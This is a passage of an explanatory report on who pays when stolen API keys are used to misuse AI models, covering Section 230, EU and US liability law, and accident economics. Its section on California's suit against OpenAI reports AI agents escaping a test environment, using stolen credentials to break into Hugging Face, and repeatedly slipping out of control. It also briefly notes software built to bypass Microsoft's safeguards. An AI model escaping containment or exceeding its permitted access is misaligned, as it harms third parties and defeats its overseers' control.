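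Anonymity is the hardest to assess. A person who pays by card leaves a trail, and the platform can ban the account after the first complaint. That would deter some fraudsters, but a professional probably has other stolen accounts. Anonymity may also be why nobody can find the fraudster, so the outsider cannot sue the person most responsible. But losing the chance to sue is a different loss from the fraud, and courts may not compensate it.

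The outsider has to prove all this on the balance of probabilities, usually without testimony from the fraudster, the only person who knows what they would have done otherwise. If the evidence leaves it as likely as not that the fraudster would have used another account, the outsider loses.

A careless act can only have caused what came after it. If the decisive messages came at hour 35, the platform's failure to act on the report at hour 30 may have been a cause alongside the leak. The firm's own failure to delete the key may also have been a cause, if the firm could have deleted it.

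### Whether Section 230 protects the platform

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. A court can't treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Section 230 is probably a weak defence for a platform that sells access to an AI model, because the model generates the answers.

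Under Section 230, anyone who helped create or develop information, even in part, is one of its providers. This weakens any argument by the platform that the thief asked for the fraudulent messages and the model was only a tool. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said it doesn't cover what generative AI produces.

Recent cases point the same way but don't settle the matter. In July 2026, Google failed to win dismissal of a lawsuit over false statements its AI had made about the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A July 2026 post in Techdirt's *liability* archive describes a Munich court's order against Google over false claims in its AI search summaries, which the court treated as Google's own content. The German court wasn't applying Section 230, but an American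 court would have to consider much the same question.

Part of the outsider's claim may avoid Section 230. A complaint that the platform ignored a theft report for ten hours concerns its handling of an account, so it doesn't depend on treating the platform as a publisher. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue a website for failing to warn her about criminals who were using it to find victims, because she wasn't asking it to remove anyone's posts.

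Section 230 still helps companies that only carry other people's words, such as the email service that delivered the scam messages. Social media companies relied on it in the Buffalo litigation. Goldman's *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* describes how an intermediate New York court sided with them, by three votes to two, on Section 230 and free-speech grounds. Sixteen months later, the state's top court also ruled for them, but on causation.

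In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and doesn't make a company immune from being sued, according to Techdirt's *section 230* archive. Even a platform with a good Section 230 defence may therefore have to spend longer in that circuit's federal courts before it wins.

AI companies can also raise a First Amendment defence. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and she is contesting OpenAI's free-speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. That defence would be weaker in the outsider's case, because the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud.

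### How jurors might assign the blame

If the claim reaches a jury, the jurors usually decide each party's percentage of fault. Some may want to blame the AI, which can't be a defendant. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to that blame.

They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that relied on a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The experiment had three phases:

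1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself.
2. After learning that an AI can't bear legal fault, they divided it again among the other three.
3. They learned legal rules about who pays, and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed the amounts.

In the first phase, 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks blamed the AI in at least one case. When they had to move that blame, they moved some of it to the victim or the user instead of the deployer in 27% to 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on the measure.

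The gap between those figures comes from what counts as moving blame away from the deployer. Three participants began with the same shares, and the second phase separated them:

| Answer | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
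| Participant C, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the deployer. B divided it among the others in proportion to the blame they already had. The 73% figure counts answers like both B's and C's, because the deployer took on less than the AI's full share. The 27% figure counts only answers like C's, where the victim or user took on more blame than a proportional split would give them. The 27% figure is better evidence of a bias against victims and users, since B's approach is a reasonable way to reassign the AI's share.

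If a jury in the invented case made a shift like C's, moving 15 percentage points of blame onto the outsider, the award would fall by $60,000. In the few American states where any fault by the victim bars a negligence claim, the outsider would get nothing.

The experiment can't show how jurors would treat a stolen key, because none of its four cases involved one. All of them concerned unintentional harm, and jurors who heard about a thief would probably put much of the blame on the thief, whatever they thought of the AI. The participants also worked alone, without lawyers' arguments or a jury discussion.

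The third phase is more reassuring because few participants changed their findings enough to cross a legal threshold. Among those who learned of a rule with such a threshold, 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among those who didn't. Jurors may therefore not invent fault just to hold liable a company that can pay.

### Dividing the $400,000

Suppose the outsider wins against everyone, and a jury puts 70% of the fault on the thief, 15% on the account holder, 10% on the platform and 5% on the model developer, which here is a separate company. Both this split and the earlier one of 50%, 40% and 10%, which left out the developer, are invented, and a jury could reasonably choose either.

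Under proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share, so the outsider collects $120,000 but not the thief's $280,000 share. Under joint and several liability, the outsider collects the full $400,000, and the three companies have to divide the payment among themselves.

Courts usually divide an uncollectible share in proportion to fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite an Arizona case in which two parties with 10% and 40% of the fault ended up with 20% and 80% of the loss. The same method turns the 15%, 10% and 5% here into one half, one third and one sixth:

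| Party | Fault | Proportionate liability | Joint and several liability | Joint and several, if the firm can't pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thief | 70% | $280,000 owed, nothing paid | Nothing paid | Nothing paid |
| Account holder | 15% | $60,000 | $200,000 | Nothing paid |
| Platform | 10% | $40,000 | $133,333 | $266,667 |
| Developer | 5% | $20,000 | $66,667 | $133,333 |
| Outsider receives | | $120,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

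An indemnity in the firm's contract may then move the platform's payment back to the firm.

The choice of rule matters more here than the exact percentages, because the platform pays either $40,000 or up to $266,667 for the same 10% of fault. The larger amount is hard on a company that played a small part, but proportionate liability leaves an innocent outsider with 70% of the loss.

States differ on which rule applies. California generally keeps joint and several liability for financial losses, so the outsider could collect the full $400,000 there. Texas normally applies it only to a defendant with more than half of the fault, and all three companies are well below that.

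Under the Restatement (Third), a person who is liable for failing to protect the victim from the specific risk of an intentional wrong also owes the wrongdoer's share. The firm would then be liable for up to 85% of the loss, or $340,000, and the platform for up to 80%, or $320,000, though the outsider could never collect more than $400,000 in total. The rule fits a security guard who lets in an attacker better than a firm that loses a key, because the guard's job was to protect people from that attacker. It would fit the platform best if the platform knew that someone was using the account for fraud and left it running.

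Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. Their proposal covers harm from unintentional acts, so it wouldn't clearly make anyone else pay the thief's 70%. If it applied only to the three companies' combined 30%, it would protect the outsider against the firm's bankruptcy, but the outsider would still have to collect the other 70% from the thief.

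## When the model developer must pay: product liability and AI liability proposals

The hypothetical jury that divided the $400,000 put 5% of the fault on the model developer. The developer didn't lose the key, and if a separate platform sold the access, the developer may never have dealt with the account holder. But it decided during training what the model would do for anyone with a working key, including the thief.

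### Arguments for and against charging the developer

After a key is stolen, only the developer's safeguards and any filters the platform adds protect outsiders until someone revokes the key. A developer that trains its model to refuse a type of fraud protects outsiders from that fraud whether it comes through a stolen account or one the fraudster pays for, while a firm that guards its key well protects them only from misuse of its own account.

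The developer can also spread the cost. Manufacturers that must pay for injuries raise their prices a little, so their customers together fund something like an insurance scheme. A firm that spends $200 a month on AI can't spread a $400,000 loss this way.

Developers rightly reply that no safeguard stops every misuse, and Storm-2139 built software specifically to get round Microsoft's. But a court can still ask whether the developer tested the model against common scams, or whether it fixed a known bypass within days or left it open for months. Mukherjee and Chang similarly propose treating an AI system's safety design as evidence of how careful the people behind it were. They also expect developers to borrow a defence from copyright law, arguing that the maker of a general-purpose tool with plenty of lawful uses shouldn't be liable for the unlawful ones.

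A stronger objection is that liability could make models worse for honest people. A developer that pays for every fraud, but earns only a few cents from each useful answer, has good reason to refuse any doubtful request, even though a determined fraudster can switch to another model.

Developers also know little about how other people use their software. *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, a critique of liability without fault from the think tank ECIPE, argues that this makes the risk hard to assess and insurance harder to buy. This objection is weaker for a model that runs on the developer's own servers than for software a customer installs, though a developer that sells through a cloud platform may see very little of how its model is used.

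The theft usually doesn't strengthen the case against the developer, because the fraudster could have gotten much the same model through an ordinary subscription. The developer's liability for the fraud should therefore be the same whether the fraudster stole a key or subscribed.

Vetted access is the exception. If a developer relaxes its safeguards for approved customers, such as security researchers, it has decided that the less restricted model is safe only for certain users. If it then protects that access with only a key that anyone can copy, it should expect to be held responsible for the weak check on who is using the model.

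### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers compensate people for damage from defective products, without proof of carelessness. It applies to products that reach the EU market after December 8, 2026. Models already on sale by then stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, unless the developer later changes them substantially. Developers replace their models so often that this gap will probably close within a year or two.

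The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists software as a product in Article 4. Its preamble adds that this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Selling access by API key therefore doesn't take a model outside the directive.

The preamble also says that information is not a product, and a developer would argue that a scam message is only information. The EU's top court took a similar view in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured her ankle, but the court held that bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The outsider could answer that the defective product is the software that wrote the message. The directive is too new for any court to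 have decided this.

### Whether a model that helps a thief is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's "reasonably foreseeable use" and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety.

One defect an outsider could point to is that the model's safeguards were too weak. The developer would reply that fraud isn't a foreseeable use in the directive's sense, because the preamble refers to use resulting from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". That phrase comes from a passage about obvious malfunctions, such as a bottle that explodes, so it may not settle the question. Elsewhere, the preamble says that a manufacturer stays liable when a third party exploits a security weakness in its product, which usually involves breaking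 the law.

A fraudster who asks a model for a persuasive letter and gets one has used a product that works, unlike a hacker who makes the product fail by exploiting a weakness. A kitchen knife isn't defective just because somebody can stab with it. An injured outsider has a better case if the thief had to get past a safeguard that the developer knew was broken.

The other possible defect is the key itself, since it works for anyone who copies it. If the platform and developer are separate companies, this claim concerns the platform's product. Nearly every provider uses such keys, so a court may decide that the public can't expect more security. That could change as keys tied to particular software become standard, although under Article 7 a better product on the market doesn't by itself make an older one defective.

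The directive makes either defect easier to prove than in an ordinary negligence case. Once the outsider shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses (Articles 9 and 10). If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the outsider may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, for example with evidence that the fraudster had ten other accounts.

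The developer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available (Article 11). It can't rely on this defence by arguing that safeguards always fail somewhere, because a developer that knows about a weakness has discovered it. Nor can a developer that still controls its software escape liability by showing that the weakness appeared after release.

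### Which losses count

Only human beings count as injured persons under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. The preamble excludes "pure economic loss", privacy violations and discrimination unless they come with damage that the directive covers. The table assumes that the model was defective and that the defect caused the loss.

| What the thief's use caused | Can the outsider claim under the directive? |
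| --- | --- |
| A person sends $400,000 to a fraudster | No, the loss is purely financial |
| A company sends $400,000 to a fraudster | No, and a company can't claim anyway |
| A person suffers a physical injury | Yes |
| A woman becomes ill after seeing fabricated sexual images of herself | Yes, if a doctor recognises damage to her psychological health |
| The same images invade her privacy but don't make her ill | No |
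| Malware destroys a person's family photos | Yes, but there may be no financial loss if a free backup exists |
| Malware destroys a firm's customer records | No |

The outsider in the invented case therefore gets nothing from the directive. If the fraud made the outsider ill, they could claim for treatment and lost earnings, but not for the $400,000, because that loss caused the illness rather than resulting from it. It is odd that someone can claim for deleted photographs but not for stolen life savings, though the directive deals mainly with safety and leaves other losses to each country's own law.

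### When a third party also caused the damage

Under Article 13, only the injured person's own fault, not a third party's act or omission, can reduce what the manufacturer owes them for covered losses. So neither the thief's crime nor the firm's careless handling of the key reduces the victim's claim against the developer.

Suppose the outsider's $400,000 loss had consisted of medical costs and lost earnings after an attack that the thief planned with a defective model. Under American proportionate liability, a developer with 5% of the fault would owe $20,000. Under the directive, it would owe the whole $400,000, and the outsider wouldn't need to find the thief or sue the firm.

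The victim may also have a claim against the platform. If the platform puts its own name on the model, or builds it into its own defective product, it counts as a manufacturer and is jointly and severally liable. If it just distributes the model, it is liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. An account holder who only used the model isn't liable under the directive.

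Article 15 stops companies from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, but it doesn't clearly stop them from passing the cost on afterwards. A developer that paid $400,000 could seek a share from the account holder under national law, or under an indemnity like the ones AWS and OpenAI use. The small firm could still end up with the loss, but the victim wouldn't have to wait while the companies argued.

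### The AI Liability Directive that the EU dropped

A second law might have helped with purely financial losses. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier to win fault-based claims under national law, for whatever losses that law compensates.

The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link between a company's fault and its AI's output. The claimant would first have had to prove the fault, show that it had probably influenced the output, and prove that the output led to the damage. If the AI wasn't high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

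If the outsider had proved that the developer ignored a known bypass, in breach of a legal duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, a court could have presumed that the neglect caused the model to write the scam messages. The outsider would still have had to prove that those messages caused the loss, which is difficult if the fraudster could have written similar ones elsewhere.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. It formally withdrew the proposal that October. Some governments had doubted that the law was needed alongside the new Product Liability Directive, and the Commission was under pressure to cut regulation. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

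Europeans who lose money to a thief's use of AI must rely on their own country's rules on fault. French law compensates purely financial losses fairly readily, while German negligence law usually doesn't, so victims of the same fraud could recover their losses in France but not in Germany.

### Federal law in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and it isn't settled whether software is a product. Mukherjee and Chang point out that the Restatement's definition centres on "tangible personal property". In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed over a chatbot that a teenager had used before his suicide, but the parties agreed to settle, so no appeal court reviewed the decision. Even where software counts as a product, product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses.

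The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and Congress hasn't passed it. Developers would be liable for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer, roughly whoever puts the system to use, could be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it.

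That wording on misuse doesn't fit a stolen key well. The thief, who can't be found, intentionally misused the model, while the account holder was only careless. An outsider would therefore have to argue that the model's design was defective, much as in Europe.

Others in Washington want to limit developers' exposure to state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A second attempt to pass such a ban, in that year's defence bill, also failed. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) reports that 36 state attorneys general signed a letter opposing it.

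President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful conduct with their models, which would include fraud committed with a stolen key. But the recommendation would have kept states' general laws, including those against fraud, so an ordinary negligence claim might survive. No such ban stopped Colorado or California from acting later that year.

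### Colorado's rule for sharing fault

Colorado is the only state in this group whose new law specifies how to divide fault between AI companies, and it does so only for discrimination claims. The law, signed on May 14, covers software that influences decisions on jobs, housing, loans, insurance and similar matters (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Its duties begin on January 1, 2027. It gives individuals no new right to sue, and its fault rules apply to discrimination suits under existing law.

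The law replaces a broader one from 2024 that never took effect. The law firm Krieg DeVault notes that the new version drops the duty of reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry had said the old law would drive companies out of Colorado. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission still wasn't satisfied.

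According to Holland & Knight (2026), the signed law divides fault between developers and deployers by their relative responsibility and doesn't create joint and several liability. A developer isn't liable when a deployer uses its system in a way the developer didn't intend. Contract terms that make one company cover another's discrimination are void.

Under the introduced version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". The bill doesn't mention stolen keys or logins. It seems very unlikely to cover a thief's fraud, because a scam message isn't a decision about somebody's job or loan.

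A legislature could still copy the formula into a law on stolen keys. The table applies it to the $400,000, using the earlier 70%, 15%, 10% and 5% split and treating the firm and the platform as deployers. Colorado's bill divides fault only among developers and deployers, so a literal reading leaves the thief's 70% out of the calculation.

| Version of the rule | Firm | Platform | Developer | Outsider receives if the firm can't pay |
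| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three share by relative fault | $200,000 | $133,333 | $66,667 | $200,000 |
| Developer not liable for unintended uses | $240,000 | $160,000 | $0 | $160,000 |

The second version would nearly always protect the developer, because no developer markets its model for fraud. That makes sense for a hiring tool, where the employer chooses how to use the software and can be sued. In a stolen-key case, the thief chooses how to use the model but is missing, so the rule would move the developer's share of the liability onto the firm and the platform.

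Colorado's ban on indemnities would help the firm more if a legislature copied it, because AWS then couldn't make the firm repay the part of an award that resulted from AWS's own ten-hour delay.

### Frontier-model laws in California and New York

California and New York have passed laws for developers of the most powerful models, but these mostly require planning and reporting. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but victims can't sue under the law.

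The law requires developers to report "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" if it results in death or injury. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and someone who copies them can run the model without the developer. A stolen API key doesn't give the thief the weights, and the provider can still cut off access.

The EU's AI Act similarly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and the equipment it runs on, and doesn't set rules for customers' keys.

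New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in June 2025, listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" among the incidents a developer might have to report. Use of a stolen key would fit those words, but the developer would have to report it only if the incident showed an increased risk of catastrophic harm. The bill also treated a developer's conduct as causing harm inflicted by another person only if that conduct was a substantial factor, the other person's act was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it.

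That is a good short test for stolen-key cases, though it applied only to disasters in the bill. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would revise it, and the 2026 amendments brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

### Bills that would create or limit liability

In ordinary lawsuits, California has since January 2026 barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". They may still dispute foreseeability and causation, and blame other parties. The ban won't often matter for a stolen key, because the model acted on the thief's instructions.

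A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable to non-users harmed by a model's conduct if that conduct would be a tort or a crime for a human. The bill excluded harm that the user intended or could have foreseen. That exception makes sense when there is a user to sue, but it would defeat a non-user's claim over fraud committed with a stolen key, because the thief intended the fraud.

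A 2026 Illinois bill would instead shield developers of frontier models from liability for the largest disasters, provided they had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. A $400,000 fraud is far below the bill's threshold, so the bill would not affect the outsider. The proposed federal RISE Act would protect developers when professionals such as doctors rely on AI in their work, so it would not apply to a thief's use either.

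None of these laws and bills mentions stolen API keys or cloud logins. The table shows how close each comes.

| Law or bill | Status | Effect on the developer | Nearest it comes to a stolen key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI LEAD Act, federal | Introduced September 2025 | Liable for defective AI systems | Intentional misuse by a deployer |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Duties start January 2027 | Shares fault in discrimination suits | Uses the developer didn't intend |
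| California SB 53 | In force | Must report; state penalties | Unauthorized access to model weights |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Must report; state penalties | "Unauthorized use", in the 2025 version |
| Rhode Island bill | Introduced 2025 | Strictly liable to non-users | Leaves out harm the user intended |
| Illinois bill | Introduced 2026 | Protected after the largest disasters | Nothing |

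### California's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit filed in November 2026 may show how American courts decide what an AI developer should have foreseen. In July, AI agents escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

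The state relies heavily on what OpenAI already knew. According to the complaint, OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, had removed safeguards for testing, and had missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents were getting out. It learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

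OpenAI hasn't accepted this account. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the safeguards it has strengthened since.

OpenAI's own agents used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face, but no thief used a customer's stolen key to reach the model. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, explained that the models had been told to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company.

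The state's case is easier to make than the outsider's would be in a stolen-key case, because OpenAI was running the models itself with safeguards removed. No criminal came between its decisions and the harm, and no account holder shares the blame. The state is also suing for public nuisance and unfair business practices. It wants a court to change how OpenAI works and take the company's profits from the practices the state objects to, but it isn't seeking compensation for Hugging Face.

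The argument about warnings could still apply here. If a company's own warnings help to prove that it foresaw an attack by its agents, then OpenAI's advice about leaked keys and the misuse that follows could help an outsider prove that OpenAI foresaw that misuse. But companies might respond by publishing fewer of the warnings that customers need.

The nuisance claim is less likely to succeed when a key is stolen. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld an order making three companies pay to clean up lead paint, because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. A developer whose terms forbid fraud hasn't promoted its model to fraudsters, so the outsider would need another reason to hold it responsible for what a thief did.

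## Comparing the possible rules, with a worked example

No AI law or bill in Europe or America mentions stolen API keys, so whoever writes a rule for them is fairly free to choose. Economists who study accident law judge a rule by the total of losses and the money people spend preventing them. Moving a loss from one party to another doesn't by itself change that total, but the choice of rule matters because a party that expects to pay for a loss has a reason to prevent it.

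### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

The idea of the least-cost avoider comes largely from Guido Calabresi. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) compared it with the formula for carelessness that Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1947. Under Hand's formula, people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the loss it would be expected to prevent, so a court has to estimate both amounts. Hirschoff and Calabresi proposed that courts ask only which party was better placed to compare those costs and act on the comparison, and make that party pay.

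Whether the platform or the firm is better placed to prevent harm from a stolen key depends on the precaution. A platform sees the spending of thousands of customers and can work out whether a spending cap is worthwhile. A firm that spends $200 a month will probably not see a theft until its own key is stolen. But only the firm knows how many copies of its key exist and which contractor still has one.

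### Ten thousand accounts

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts, 1% of them have a key stolen each year, and each theft produces a $20,000 bill. Account holders could halve the number of thefts by restricting their keys and replacing them regularly, at a cost of $60 an account. The platform could also turn on a spending cap by default, which would cost it $300,000 a year and cut the average bill per theft to $4,000.

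Without either precaution there are 100 thefts a year, which cost $2 million. Now suppose each theft also causes $30,000 of harm to outsiders. The cap doesn't reduce this harm, because a fraud may need only a few dollars' worth of messages. The table is in millions of dollars a year.

| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Stolen usage | Total for the bill | Outsider harm | Total with outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
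| Neither | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Key care | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Cap | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

If only the bill for stolen usage counts, the cap alone is the best choice, because adding key care costs $600,000 and saves only $200,000 of stolen usage. If harm to outsiders also counts, the same $600,000 saves $1.7 million, so both precautions are worth paying for.

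A rule that considers only bills would therefore give customers no reason to protect their keys. The platform is the least-cost avoider of the bill, but the account holders are the least-cost avoiders of harm to outsiders, at least until a model developer can refuse fraudulent requests more cheaply.

### Which numbers would reverse this

Both precautions remain worthwhile under fairly large changes to most of the figures. Each row below changes one number and keeps the rest the same.

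| Number | Assumed | Both stop being best if it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outsider harm per theft | $30,000 | Below $8,000 (use the cap alone) |
| Cost of key care per account | $60 | Above $170 (cap alone) |
| Share of thefts that key care prevents | 50% | Below about 18% (cap alone) |
| Accounts that lose a key each year | 1% | Below about 0.4% (one precaution is enough) |
| Yearly cost of the cap | $300,000 | Above $800,000 (key care alone) |
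| Platform's own cost, as a share of list price | 100% | Below 37.5% (key care alone) |

The outsider-harm figure is the least certain, since nobody knows how often a stolen key leads to harm. Some of that harm would have happened without the theft, because a fraudster can often buy an ordinary subscription instead. If more than about 73% of the harm would have happened anyway, stolen keys add less than $8,000 of harm per theft, and the cap alone is again the best rule.

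The cap's cost has to include the trouble it causes honest customers. If a few lose service in a busy week, and this costs an average of $50 per account per year, the cap's cost reaches the $800,000 limit.

The last row matters because the first table counts stolen usage at list price, which is presumably more than the platform's own cost. Platforms don't publish that cost. If it were a quarter of list price, a theft would cost $5,000, or $1,000 with the cap. Counting only the bill, the cap would still be the best choice, at $400,000 compared with $500,000 for doing nothing. With harm to outsiders included, key care alone would cost $2.35 million, compared with $2.45 million for both precautions.

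List price reflects the platform's loss more accurately when its machines are full, because each stolen request then displaces one that a customer would have paid for.

### When several parties can take care

The total shows which precautions are worth having, but people choose precautions based on their own costs. The economist Steven Shavell has done much of the formal work on how liability affects that choice. In his basic case, only one party can take precautions. It spends *x* on them, an accident happens with probability *p(x)*, and the harm is *h*. The best level of care minimizes *x + p(x)h*.

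For one account without a cap, counting only the bill, taking no care costs 1% of $20,000, or $200 a year. Taking care costs $60 plus 0.5% of $20,000, or $160 in total, so an account holder who has to pay the whole bill will take care. With the cap, taking no care costs $40 and taking care costs $80, so a sensible account holder won't take care. If the account holder must also pay outsiders, taking no care costs $340 and taking care costs $230, which makes care worthwhile again.

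Under strict liability, the party that pays for the harm takes the right amount of care, but the other party has no reason to take any because its losses are compensated. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for accidents* that negligence rules can solve this. If courts set the standard of care correctly, each party takes care, one to avoid liability and the other because it must then bear its own losses. Comparative fault works too. But courts need to know how each party's care affects the risk, and few judges know how much a restricted key reduces theft.

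Courts also make mistakes, and an uncertain standard can push people into taking too much care. A platform that fears a jury will find it acted too slowly may freeze honest customers' accounts at the first sign of unusual activity. A published list of duties with deadlines, like Singapore's for banks, reduces that fear.

Another weakness of negligence is that a careful party pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has little reason to limit its activity. A platform could meet every duty and still open high-limit accounts for anyone who asks, and a firm could restrict its keys properly but issue 500 of them. Shavell showed that when both sides affect the risk, no ordinary liability rule leads both to choose the right levels of care and activity.

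The account holder's bill also differs from the outsider's loss because the account holder is the platform's customer. Shavell notes that customers who know a product's risks will pay less for a risky one, which gives a firm a reason to make it safer even without liability. But Google's customers could hardly have foreseen that a Maps key would one day give access to Gemini, so they could hardly have demanded a lower price for that risk. The outsider never chose the platform and has no way to bargain with it.

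### When the party at fault can't pay

Small account holders may not respond to a large liability at all. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats the accident as if it cost $30,000, because nobody can collect more.

The same reasoning applies to the 10,000 accounts. Under strict liability, protecting its keys halves a firm's chance of having to pay, so spending $60 on care is worthwhile only if the firm has more than $12,000 to lose. Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing, so the same spending is worthwhile for any firm with more than $6,000 to lose. Shavell proves more generally that low assets weaken the incentive to take care under both rules, but less under negligence.

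Strict liability gives firms even less incentive to take care when harm goes untraced. A fraud victim usually has no idea that the scammer used a stolen account. If courts identify the account in one case out of ten, a firm expects to pay an average of $3,000 for $30,000 of harm. Adding the $4,000 capped bill brings its expected cost to $7,000 per theft, too little to make care worthwhile under strict liability. The textbook remedy is to multiply the award by ten, to $300,000, so that the average payment matches the harm. But a firm with $12,000 can't pay that, so the remedy does nothing where it is most needed.

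Shavell lists other responses, including regulation and liability for a party that has some control over the one that can't pay. The platform has such control because it issued the key and can switch it off. If it were liable for its customers, it would have a reason to check how they store keys or to require insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) warns that such conditions can keep people with few assets out of useful activities. Here, they would first exclude people such as students with weekend projects.

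Regulation may deal with harm to outsiders better than lawsuits do. Liability relies on victims knowing what happened to them, and people harmed through a stolen key seldom do. A law requiring new keys to expire, or to work only from named servers, doesn't depend on anyone tracing a scam.

### Who can spread the loss

A theft is rare for any one account but can be disastrous when it happens, whereas the platform can predict its yearly losses across all accounts. If the platform in the example pays for the cap and absorbs the remaining stolen usage, it spends $700,000 a year, or $70 an account. Passing that on would raise prices by about 3% for customers who spend $200 a month. Without the cap, the cost would be $200 an account, or about 8%. Most small firms would rather pay $70 every year than face a 1% chance of a $20,000 bill.

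Spreading losses makes careful customers pay for careless ones. A platform could reduce this by charging less for restricted keys. *Private Disordering*, an article on payment card fraud, takes a similar approach. It defends the federal limits on what cardholders owe and argues that merchants should have more freedom in pricing, so that the cost of fraud becomes visible.

The outsider is the worst placed to spread anything. A person who has lost $400,000 can't raise prices to get it back.

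### The liability matrix

Calabresi and Shavell wrote about accidents in general. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) proposed a "liability matrix" for AI, which divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to whether the system keeps changing after release, and whether the problem came from outside events or from somebody's deliberate behaviour.

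| Source of the problem | System released once | System updated continuously |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside events, such as data going out of date | Developer | Developer |
| Deliberate behaviour, such as an attack on the system | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

The paper's example of a system released once is a camera that reads number plates at a car park. If the country changes its plates, the developer must update the software. If somebody drives in with a fake plate, the car park's operator bears the loss.

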